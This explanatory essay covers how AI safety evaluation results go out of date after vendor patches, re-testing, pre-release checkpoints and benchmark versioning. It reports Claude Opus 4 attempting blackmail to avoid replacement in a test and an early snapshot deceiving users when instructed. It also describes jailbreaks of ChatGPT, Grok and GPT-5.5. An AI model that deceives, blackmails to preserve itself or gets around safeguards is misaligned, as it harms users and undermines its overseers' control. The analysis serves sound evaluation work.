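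Showing that a fix is item-specific takes far fewer prompts than showing that it also helped in general. With 200 prompts in each run, the gap between 2% on the old prompts and 15% on the fresh ones is almost five standard errors. The improvement from 20% to 15% is only 1.3 standard errors, so the evaluator could not tell whether the model had become any safer on unseen requests. With 1,000 prompts in each run, the 95% interval for that 5-point improvement is about 2 to 8 points.

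A paraphrase of the original request tests whether the patch depends on particular words. Changing the person, setting or language tests whether the patch covers the rest of the category, and a longer conversation tests whether it still works when the request is split across several messages. Evaluators should report results for each type of variant separately, because a patch may work well on paraphrases and fail in another language.

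Grok's patch may have been item-specific, protecting only women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a reporter from The Verge got Grok to undress photographs of himself through the app, the website and the chatbot interface on X. The evidence for a women-only patch is thin, however, because Bouchaud's test on Grok Imagine had worked with a picture of someone who appeared to be a woman. Running the same requests on matched photographs of men and women would settle the question. Reuters had reporters of both sexes but did not publish separate counts.

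### OpenAI's image-prompt fix

A vendor can patch one prompt and still leave similar ones working, as a 2026 case shows. Mindgard, a British AI security firm, found that a slightly altered version of a popular, humorous prompt made ChatGPT generate violent and sexualised images. The BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images* reports that the firm alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. Mindgard believes that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that users could easily get around the block.

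After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard made further small changes and still obtained concerning images. OpenAI had also said it had fixed an earlier problem, in which Mindgard created nude deepfakes by swapping in real people's faces. Mindgard's researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made by another method.

This is good evidence that the fixes were incomplete, but not that they did nothing. The BBC reports no success rates, so a variant that used to work every time might now work one time in twenty. OpenAI was also still introducing protections, and Mindgard may have tested before they were all in place. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures, though the BBC did see some of the images.

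Two honest testers can also disagree when a prompt works only some of the time. Mindgard later found that the technique worked on Grok and supplied a video of it. But Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused when its reporters tried the prompt. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If a prompt works 10% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing only refusals. Evaluators should therefore set the number of attempts per prompt before the first test and use the same number in the re-test. Otherwise a vendor and a researcher can reach opposite conclusions about a fix because one of them tried the prompt more times.

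### When is a published result out of date?

A vendor that has patched its system can reasonably object to a headline about its old failure rate, since new customers will get the patched version and testing is meant to find and fix faults. Companies also have less reason to hurry if one that repairs a fault within a day gets the same coverage as one that ignores it for months. OpenAI responded to the BBC in this spirit, describing new safeguards and not disputing the images. xAI, by contrast, repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

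Evaluators answer that a claimed fix still needs to be re-tested. The vendor knows what it changed, but it benefits from saying that the change worked, and it may have checked only the prompts on its list. Outsiders still found failures after xAI and OpenAI each announced fixes. A patch in January also doesn't undo the harm to the women whose pictures Grok altered in December, or make the December figures wrong.

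Authorities have differed over how much proof to require. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement. The British regulator Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The European Commission promised to assess the changes carefully and opened an investigation on 26 January. InternetUA reports that, in June, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

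Much of the disagreement goes away when evaluators treat "the old score no longer describes this system" and "this system is now safe" as separate claims. A credible announcement is enough to support the first, and the evaluator should promptly add a dated note, but the second needs a re-test. Hiding the patch from readers would be unfair, but raising the vendor's score based only on a press statement would be unfair to its rivals.

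Without rules for re-tests, vendors will have an incentive to keep asking for them. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate stays at 20% and each re-test uses 200 newly drawn prompts. The lowest of five results will be about 17% on average, even though the chatbot hasn't improved. The evaluator should publish every re-test, not only the latest or the best. Other vendors in the comparison should be offered re-tests too, since some may have patched their systems without announcing it.

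If an evaluator cannot afford a re-test or the vendor refuses access, the evaluator can still publish the original result, but should report it in the past tense (the chatbot "gave" unsafe responses to 20% of prompts in the test window). A note should state that the vendor claims to have fixed the problem and that nobody has independently checked the fix.

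## Testing before release while the developer is still changing the system

Many developers let outside evaluators test a model before release so that they can fix faults before the public uses it. The evaluator gets access to an early checkpoint for some days or weeks and reports what went wrong. The developer then trains the model further, edits its system prompt or adds filters, and releases the result. Unless the evaluator tests the model again after these changes, its findings describe a version that the public never uses.

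Such findings are still useful because they show that the developer's training could produce the fault, that the developer knew about it before release, and which tests to repeat on the released version. They don't show how often the released version fails. A test that finds no fault doesn't show this either, because further training can introduce faults as well as remove them.

An evaluator who starts two months before release leaves plenty of time for repairs, but each repair makes the tested version less like the released one. Starting three days before release means testing something close to the real product, but the evaluator may find a fault that nobody has time to fix. The best arrangement is probably a broad early test followed by a shorter test of the launch candidate (the version the developer intends to release), covering whatever failed the first time and some new prompts.

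### Which version outsiders received

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicator sheets describe the access that eight companies gave outside evaluators. In its entries on biological and chemical risk, the institute also notes which companies ran their final safety tests on the version they released.

| Company and model | Version outside evaluators received | Final safety tests on the released version |
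|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early or pre-release snapshots | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview of 6 May | No statement |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Included a model without refusal training | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Included a model without refusal training | Yes |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | No statement |

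A company can get a "yes" in the last column by running the final round of tests itself, even if no outsider tested the released version. Anthropic has a "yes", but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sheets list its access date as 22 September 2025, a week before the date in the released model's name. Outside evaluators also sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that the company could try to reproduce them and compare them with its own results on the snapshots and the final version. That helps, but it leaves the developer to check whether its own repairs worked.

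Google's outside evaluators received a preview with the safety filters switched off. Judging by its date, this was the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Kowal's team found much more willing than the June release to attempt harmful persuasion. Google's evaluators studied other risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and their results might not have changed as much between versions. But readers can't assume that a preview and a release behave alike because they share a product name.

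xAI's entry is harder to interpret. The company told the institute that it released the version used in the final round of safety tests. It also said that the deepest access it gave outsiders was to a model without refusal training or filters, which can't be the public version of Grok 4. Both statements can be true if outsiders tested more than one version. xAI didn't name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them.

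Publication rules also affect which results the public sees. Evaluators who tested OpenAI's models before release were bound by a confidentiality agreement and needed the company's approval to publish that work. They could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the deployed model after release. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Evaluators are therefore less free to describe a fault if they find it in an early checkpoint than if they find it after launch.

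### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic.

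Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful system prompts. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the sole cause, and it changed the training in several ways before release. In one internal test, operators instructed the model to deceive and harm their own users. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

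When Anthropic published the card in May 2025, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It wrote that it believed the final model behaved roughly in line with other deployed models in such scenarios, based on its own automated tests of similar ones.

That belief has some support. Anthropic's and Apollo's test results had broadly agreed on the early snapshot, so a large improvement on Anthropic's tests is some evidence of improvement on Apollo's. But Anthropic's testers passed their findings on harmful content to the training team throughout development. If they did the same here, the internal tests were no longer an independent check, for the same reason that a patched chatbot needs fresh prompts.

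The card also contains evidence that some related behaviour survived. In a fictional scenario where Claude Opus 4 was about to be replaced, the final model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Earlier Claude models did so less often. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model almost no other way to avoid replacement, so the 84% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the result makes "roughly in line with other deployed models" harder to accept without a repeat of Apollo's tests. Anthropic seems to have fixed most of the system-prompt problem, but how far it fixed the other problems is uncertain.

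Anthropic handled changing versions differently when testing for dangerous capabilities. It ran most of these tests on many snapshots, found that some did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work, and gave its decision-makers the scores from every snapshot. This is cautious, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate what a model can do. For refusals, the cautious choice would be the worst score from any snapshot, but that would have misrepresented the final Claude Opus 4, since the early snapshots had a fault that Anthropic later repaired. A developer can reasonably use the worst case to decide on precautions and still report the final version's rate to the public.

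### GPT-5.5's safeguards

In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

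In Apollo's case, Anthropic retrained its model, whereas here OpenAI, according to The Decoder, updated the safety system around GPT-5.5. A developer can make safety-system updates much closer to release than it can retrain a model, which leaves evaluators less time to retest.

The six-hour figure is good evidence about the configuration that UK AISI attacked, but the test doesn't show whether the jailbreak still works on the final configuration or OpenAI fixed it. The updates might have blocked this jailbreak but not similar ones, or they might have raised the effort required from six hours to sixty.

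OpenAI's own tests can't easily rule out faults in the live service. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from offline evaluations except where it notes otherwise. An offline test can show how a model behaves, but not necessarily whether the live service has a filter set up wrongly. To rule out that kind of fault, someone has to send requests through the same access point that customers use.

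### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI has also tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, the first checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, according to the news article *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint, which the institute received later, completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

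These capability results measure what the model can do when an evaluator asks it to attack a network. A higher number doesn't mean that its safeguards became weaker.

Ten runs per checkpoint is also a very small sample. If both checkpoints were equally capable and completed 9 of the 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. UK AISI would have needed about 40 runs per checkpoint to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%. GPT-5.5's count also rose from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10 between the two publications, although UK AISI mentions no new version of that model.

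The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed this attack on an industrial control system before, which makes it more likely that the newer checkpoint is really better. UK AISI lets models process up to 100 million tokens in these simulations and expects that they would do better still with more, so the two tests of "The Last Ones" are comparable only if both had the same token limit.

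UK AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier systems can do. The counts for "The Last Ones" are too small to prove this on their own, but the conclusion is reasonable. If a developer chooses its precautions based on a pre-release test of one checkpoint and then releases a more capable one, the precautions may be too weak.

### Why results with and without safeguards age differently

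Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The first test estimates the harm someone could do after breaking or bypassing every protection, and the second estimates the harm someone could do through the product as the company offers it.

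The two answers can differ a lot. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the same group's argument, compares four models already on the market. GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The questions measured dangerous knowledge but were innocuous enough not to trigger refusals, so they stood in for a test without safeguards. When the researchers rewrote them as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. A patch that made GPT-4o refuse as often as o1 would not have changed its score on the original questions.

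However, "without safeguards" can mean two things. Some developers train a separate "helpful-only" model that refuses nothing. Others test the weights they plan to release, with their trained refusals, and switch off only the filters and other outer layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the second approach in its tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks. These two versions and the full product make three configurations, and each kind of change affects a different set of them.

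| Change | Helpful-only model | Released weights, no filters | Full product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor adds or loosens a filter | Result still applies | Result still applies | Needs a new test |
| Vendor retrains refusals | Result still applies | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| Vendor trains in new abilities | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak | Result still applies | May be too favourable | May be too favourable |

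The last row shows that a result for a model with safeguards can become outdated even if the vendor changes nothing. Nobody can try every jailbreak in advance, so Bowen and colleagues treat such a result as a lower bound on the possible harm. Results for a helpful-only model stay valid longer, but not indefinitely, because a later evaluator may get better performance from the same weights with better tools or a larger token limit.

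Claude Opus 4 is a small example of the first row. Anthropic released it with new safeguards, called ASL-3, aimed mainly at biological weapons. On simple harmful requests, the model gave harmless responses 98.43% of the time without these safeguards and 98.76% with them. The 0.33-point difference is about as large as the margin of error on either figure. But Anthropic reports that the safeguards blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts, which must have been about a fifth of all the harmful responses. If Anthropic loosened the biology filter, only the 98.43% figure would still describe the model.

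Some vendors announce that their safeguards will change. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that they would also hinder legitimate users and promised to keep reducing that effect while maintaining protection against attacks. A launch-week test of the full product would therefore have measured deliberately strict safeguards. An evaluator who wanted a result that stayed valid for longer could have also tested the weights without filters, then repeated only the full-product test after each adjustment.

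### Counting the patching as part of the system

Evaluators usually try to keep a system unchanged while they test it, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* counts the developer's daily patches as part of the system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer retrains both the chat model and its filters with each patch. The test measures how many hours skilled testers need to get a list of harmful requests fulfilled, and it adds a patch whenever a tester has had N requests fulfilled, where N is the most answers an attacker could usefully obtain in a day.

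Without the extra patches, the test would make the safeguards look too weak. Suppose the list has 60 requests and a universal jailbreak takes six hours to find, as it did with GPT-5.5. A tester might then get all 60 answers the same afternoon, after about six hours of searching. A real attacker who can use only three answers a day has to find a new jailbreak after each daily patch. Getting 60 answers then takes 20 jailbreaks, or 120 hours of searching if each takes as long as the first.

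The example sets N at three, based on expert judgement. The extra patches run only in the test, and the public service still gets one patch a day.

The result depends heavily on N. If real attackers could use six answers a day, they would need only ten jailbreaks and 60 hours, so a test with N set at three would make the safeguards look twice as strong as they are. If attackers could use only one answer a day, they would need 60 jailbreaks, and the same test would understate the safeguards' strength, which is the safer error. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose a high N.

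The design also assumes that the developer finds out about each jailbreak. The developer patches jailbreaks that the output filter catches, that someone reports online or that a tester submits for a reward. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it for weeks if the filter misses it, and the 60 answers then take six hours after all. During the test, a grader scores every answer, so the developer could easily learn about successes that it would have missed in real use. For a fair test, the developer should base its patches only on information it would have had from the public service.

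The design doesn't depend on every patch being good. If patches stop only the exact jailbreak, testers will quickly find a variant. If each of the 19 later jailbreaks takes half an hour, the total falls from 120 hours to 15.5, and the published result will show the drop. A benchmark that reruns the same prompts after a patch could miss this weakness completely.

Several other assumptions limit where the argument applies.

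- The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and causing large-scale harm takes them at least two weeks. The argument fails for harms that need only a few answers, because the damage is done before the first patch.
- The testers are at least as skilled as those novices, earn large bonuses for breaking the safeguards and have no financial stake in the developer.
- If the safeguards collapse, the developer can restore them or restrict access within a month. The safety case calls this period arbitrary. In its simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, but that depends on invented inputs.

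The case is a worked example rather than a report on a real product, and it describes its risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also covers only one route to harm. For example, the test would not detect whether nightly retraining had made a developer's chat model worse at handling conversations about self-harm.

A score from a test that includes the developer's daily patching stays valid after the next patch, but goes out of date if the developer switches to weekly patching or stops paying for reported jailbreaks. The safety case therefore has testers keep attacking the system for as long as it is in service. An outside evaluator who wanted to rely on such a score would need the dates of recent patches as well as the model's name.

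## Version rules, refreshes and the expiry of results

A benchmark's developer can decide in advance which changes will make a result expire. A result can expire because the vendor changes the tested system or because the developer changes the benchmark. MLCommons has rules for both cases in AILuminate. Other fields, including cryptography and price statistics, faced the same problems earlier.

### AILuminate's rules for vendors

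The rules first appeared with a trial version of the benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). *AILuminate* repeats most of them for version 1.0. If a vendor advertises a result, the advertised system must have the same system prompt, weights and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. A vendor that adds a new system prompt to a tested model must present the combination as untested. Vendors must also give the benchmark's version number and, once MLCommons deprecates that version, prominently label its results as "obsolete" and unfit for judging safety or making decisions.

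The 2024 wording was stricter than that of version 1.0, which forbids only a mismatch between the advertised system and the tested one. In 2024, Vidgen and colleagues wrote that the prompts, weights and safety features of an advertised system "cannot be changed", which, taken literally, would stop a vendor from patching it at all.

Another rule discourages techniques that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer. For example, a vendor is not allowed to study the topics in the hazard categories and tune its chatbot to refuse questions about them. The benchmark needs this rule because it doesn't measure usefulness, and MLCommons concedes that a system could pass without producing anything useful.

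If a vendor breaks the rules, MLCommons may withdraw its right to use the AILuminate trademarks and publicly correct the record. MLCommons can also permanently ban the system from the benchmark, even for an accidental breach. To check compliance, *AILuminate* relies on "technical measures" and periodic declarations from vendors. MLCommons' published rules and results pages don't name any vendor that it has banned or corrected. Perhaps every vendor has complied, or perhaps some breaches have gone unnoticed, since an unannounced patch is hard to detect from outside and a vendor that makes one is unlikely to declare it.

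MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also require a vendor quoting a grade to name the system, language, benchmark and version, and to state in a footnote when it retrieved the grade from the results page. The retrieval date is useful because MLCommons may update published results when it finds problems, but it isn't the test date. In September 2025 the results page still listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so a vendor could have followed the rule and put a 2025 date beside a grade for a 2024 system.

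Some entries don't identify the version either. MLCommons lists the Claude models with their snapshot dates, but GPT-4o only as "GPT-4o (API)". OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, so readers can't tell from the table which one MLCommons rated "Good".

None of these rules sets how many months a score stays valid. MLCommons ties every official score to a specific release of the benchmark, so a grade becomes obsolete when MLCommons deprecates that release. The published rules don't define when it will do so. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) found little guidance anywhere on when to retire a benchmark, and it proposes criteria for doing so fully or in part. Partial retirement would suit a benchmark like AILuminate if the prompts for one of its twelve hazard categories leaked and the rest stayed private.

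The version numbers are confusing. MLCommons called the benchmark version 1.1 in a 2025 FAQ that covers English and French, but "Safety v1.0" on its main page in June 2026. A reader who finds a grade from version 1.0 can't easily tell whether that version is still current.

### The objection from vendors who patch quickly

MLCommons treats a patched chatbot as a new system, so vendors can object that its rules disadvantage those who fix faults fastest. If a full test takes three weeks from request to grade, a vendor that patches its chatbot every four weeks can advertise a current grade for only one week in four. A rival that leaves known faults alone can advertise its grade all year, so a buyer who looks only for a valid grade would tend to choose the rival.

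Vendors can apply for a re-test, but *AILuminate* rules out evaluation on demand, because a vendor with unlimited runs could adjust its system until it got a good score. MLCommons also promises developers notice and a practice test before it includes their systems. It says it balances this against the need for timely, continually updated testing. The notice is fair to vendors but lengthens the wait for a new grade.

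A vendor can patch at any time and still truthfully report the old grade for the old system. The only penalty is that it cannot attach that grade to the patched system until the next test. This matters little if buyers weigh the grade alongside other information, but a great deal if a large customer or a regulator makes a current grade a condition of purchase.

There is also good reason not to exempt patches, since a vendor may sincerely believe an update is harmless or an improvement and be wrong, as OpenAI was with the flattering version of GPT-4o. An exemption for changes the vendor considers safe would let the vendor judge the safety of its own model.

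### How FIPS 140 handles patches

The US government has had a strict rule of this kind for decades under FIPS 140, its standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software components that encrypt data). Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results and issue a certificate for the exact versions tested. If the vendor repairs a flaw, the repaired version isn't validated until the two agencies have reviewed the change.

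The consequences go beyond a lost advertising claim, because NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection at all for sensitive federal data. An agency may therefore have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one that has not yet been validated. Reviews have often taken months, so the vendors' objection has merit in this field.

NIST kept the strict rule but made the review depend on what changed. If nothing relevant to security has changed, the vendor needs only a light review. Fixes for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities go through a separate, shorter review that focuses testing on the changes. A heavily modified module goes through full validation again. Certificates normally expire after five years. The module then moves to a historical list, so agencies shouldn't buy it for new systems but may keep using it in existing ones after weighing the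 risk.

AI evaluators could adopt intermediate statuses. LMArena, which runs the Arena leaderboard, already has one. If it tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A safety benchmark could label a system "patched since testing, spot check passed" instead of choosing between "tested" and "untested".

The light review is harder to copy. Engineers can often show that a change to a module's documentation or installer can't affect its encryption, and they can compare the module's output with known correct answers. Nobody can show in advance that a new sentence in a system prompt affects only the responses it was meant to affect, so a chatbot's light review would have to be a short test. If a system gave unsafe responses to 1% of prompts before a patch, detecting a rise to 3% with the usual 80% power would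 take about 770 prompts in each run, or 6% of AILuminate's 12,000 official English prompts. A test of that size could catch a badly broken safeguard within a day or two, and a full test could follow on the ordinary schedule.

### What the law requires after a change

Lawmakers have mostly avoided voiding results every time a model changes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies.

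The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of models that may pose systemic risks submit a safety report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and serious incidents. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

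An ordinary edit to a system prompt would probably trigger neither requirement, although MLCommons would consider the edited chatbot a new system. The legal thresholds are better suited to very large-scale harms, where a minor edit rarely changes the overall risk. They are less useful to someone choosing a chatbot for teenagers, since a patch could make its responses about self-harm noticeably worse without "substantially" modifying the model.

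The code may also require a developer to update its report when the model hasn't changed, if new developments have undermined the validity of its earlier evaluations. Benchmark results can lose validity in the same way.

### When the reference model improves

AILuminate's grades can also shift because the reference used to set them changes. *AILuminate* builds the reference from the two models that do best on the benchmark among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the higher of their unsafe-response rates, both overall and for each hazard. *AILuminate* predicts that as small models improve, the reference will become safer and the standard will rise.

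Suppose the best two small models have unsafe-response rates of 1.6% and 2%. The reference is the higher of the two, 2%, so a chatbot at 2.8% has 1.4 times the reference rate and is graded "Good". If a new small model then scores 1.2%, it replaces the 2% model in the best two, and the reference falls to 1.6%. The same chatbot, unchanged, now has 1.75 times the reference rate and drops to "Fair". A better chatbot at 0.9% drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

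The published grades suggest that a real shift could be large. MLCommons grades Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, as "Very Good", meaning its rate is at most half the reference rate. A different small model must therefore set the reference, and that model is "Good" by definition. If another small model matched Gemma and MLCommons recalculated, the reference rate would fall by at least half. The old reference model would then have at least twice the new rate and would drop to "Fair" or "Poor", even though its weights had not changed. AILuminate's error band covers only grader mistakes, so it does not include this kind of shift.

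A moving reference raises the standard as systems improve, which suits a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is competitive this year. MLCommons defines "Good" in these terms, as the minimum acceptable level "given the present state of the art". For tracking one vendor over several years, the unsafe-response rate on fixed prompts is more informative than the grade, because a vendor could halve its rate and keep the same grade if the reference rate also halved.

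### Why prompts need replacing

Fixed prompts don't stay informative for long. They may leak into training data, vendors may tune their systems to them, and eventually most systems handle nearly all of them safely. In a post about its plans for AILuminate, MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmark quality, which assessed 26 benchmarks. The median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate got 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the appendix to *AILuminate* contains what appears to be an early version of the BenchRisk questionnaire. AILuminate's developers therefore probably knew the criteria in advance, which makes their 75 less informative than the low median for the other benchmarks.

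AILuminate has reserve prompts that can replace old ones. MLCommons plans to retire prompts based on how they perform instead of on a fixed schedule, using item response theory, a method from standardised school and medical exams. In a common form of the theory, the probability that a system handles a prompt safely is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's overall level of safety, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. Take two systems with θ = 2 and θ = 4, and let a = 1. On a hard prompt with b = 2, they respond safely 50% and 88% of the time, so the prompt distinguishes them well. On an easy prompt with b = −2, the figures are 98.2% and 99.8%. To tell the two systems apart reliably, an evaluator would need about 650 easy prompts but only about 20 hard ones.

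After each round of retirements, MLCommons plans to check whether the remaining prompts still cover all 12 hazard categories and a good range of difficulty, and to commission new prompts to fill any gaps. Staff, volunteers, qualified members of the public and hired specialists would write the new prompts. When the automated grader gives uncertain results for the responses to a prompt, human reviewers would decide. MLCommons was still building the first parts of this system in 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

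Replacing easy prompts with harder ones raises the unsafe-response rate even if no system has become less safe. Suppose every system now handles 700 of 1,000 prompts safely, and one chatbot fails 10% of the remaining 300. Its unsafe-response rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If the evaluator replaces the 700 with prompts as difficult as the other 300, the same chatbot fails about 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A newspaper comparing the two editions could wrongly report that the chatbot had become three times as dangerous.

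Relative grades reduce this effect because the reference is tested on the harder prompts too. If the reference's rate also rises from 3% to 10%, the chatbot stays at "Good". This doesn't help with the top grade, which requires a rate under 0.1% however hard the prompts are.

Prompts that every system passes don't help with ranking, but they can still be worth keeping as unscored tests. They can reveal when a later patch breaks something every vendor had got right.

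Continuously replacing prompts also conflicts with the rules on versions. MLCommons permits comparisons only between results from the same version and language. If prompts changed every week under one version number, two vendors tested a month apart would take different tests, but their results would appear comparable. MLCommons says it will record prompt changes in each release, which solves the problem as long as prompts change only when a new numbered version is released.

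### Linking two editions

An evaluator can make old and new scores comparable by running several systems on both editions in the same week. With a longer gap, a vendor might patch a system between the two runs. For example, an evaluator could run four systems on both editions, each with 1,000 prompts.

| System | Old edition | New edition | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 2.0 |
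| B | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| C | 8% | 15% | 1.9 |
| D | 12% | 24% | 2.0 |

The new prompts produce about twice as many unsafe responses from each system. The rates add up to 53 on the new edition and 27 on the old one, which gives a conversion factor of 1.96. Suppose system E takes only the new edition and gets 9%, while a system that the vendor has since withdrawn got 6% on the old one. E's 9% corresponds to about 4.6% on the old edition, so E is probably the safer of the two despite its higher raw rate.

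The factor is an estimate with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.25, which puts E's equivalent rate between 4.0% and 5.3% before allowing for chance in E's own result. System A adds little precision because it failed only 20 prompts on one edition and 40 on the other. A good set of linking systems therefore includes some with fairly high failure rates, even if buyers have no interest in them.

A single conversion factor fails in several situations.

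- **Very unsafe systems.** A system with a 60% rate on the old edition can't have 120% on the new one. Converting odds instead of rates avoids this. The odds of an unsafe response are the unsafe share divided by the safe share, and multiplying them by 2.1 gives 4%, 10%, 15% and 22% for the four systems, close to the observed rates. It turns 60% into 76%.
- **Item-specific fixes.** Suppose system F gets 3% on the old edition and 15% on the new one, where the factor predicts about 6%. F's vendor may have patched only the old prompts. Including F among the linking systems would raise the factor to 2.27 and make every other converted score look too good. The evaluator should leave F out of the calculation and report the gap, which is a finding in its own right.
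- **Uneven changes in difficulty.** Suppose the new self-harm prompts produce three times as many failures as the old ones, and the new fraud prompts the same number. Two systems have 6% on the old edition, but one fails only on self-harm and the other only on fraud. On the new edition the first gets 18% and the second 6%. They need a separate factor for each category.

F is also the reason to use more than two or three linking systems. With only two, an evaluator who saw factors of 2 and 5 couldn't tell which was abnormal.

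Small open models make the best linking systems because an evaluator can keep the files and run the same weights years later. Closed models may have been patched or withdrawn by then. The AILuminate benchmark already tests small open models for its reference, and the paper *AILuminate* lists comparing results on new and old prompts as an adopted practice, mainly for spotting leaks. MLCommons could therefore publish conversion factors without much extra testing. It would need to keep running the old reference models for at least one edition after replacing them, because if the reference and the prompts changed together, nobody could separate their effects on a grade.

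### A consumer price index for security

Government statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation. People stop buying some goods and start buying others, so statisticians regularly update the basket of goods whose prices they track. They link the old and new baskets by pricing both in the same period. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a similar approach for benchmarks for AI agents in computer security. The tasks would form a representative basket that changes as companies patch software, upgrade servers and encounter new kinds of attack.

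Security benchmarks arguably age particularly quickly. CyberGym, for example, consists of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities. As software makers fix them and researchers publish explanations, a model trained later may remember the answers instead of working them out. Older datasets for detecting network intrusions became obsolete within two years but stayed in use for more than a decade. Evaluators could avoid repeating this by holding new rounds every few months, as some software-testing competitions do, or by regularly generating new tasks from public vulnerability databases.

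A price index is a useful model for updating a benchmark, but less useful for deciding what to include. Statisticians survey households to learn how much they spend on rent or bread, and they weight the prices accordingly. Public catalogues offer a rough equivalent for software vulnerabilities. Only vendors have good data on the harmful requests people make to chatbots, and outsiders rarely see it. AILuminate uses 1,000 prompts for each hazard category instead of weighting them by frequency, so defamation counts as much as suicide and self-harm. This is defensible for a benchmark, but the total isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users receive harmful responses.

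A change in weights can move an index as much as a change in the systems it measures. Suppose a chatbot fails 2% of fraud prompts and 10% of self-harm prompts. With equal weights, its score is 6%. If the evaluator learns that self-harm makes up three-quarters of real requests in the two categories and adjusts the weights to match, the score rises to 8%, although the chatbot's responses are the same. Statisticians publish the weights for their indexes, and evaluators would have to do the same for a safety index.

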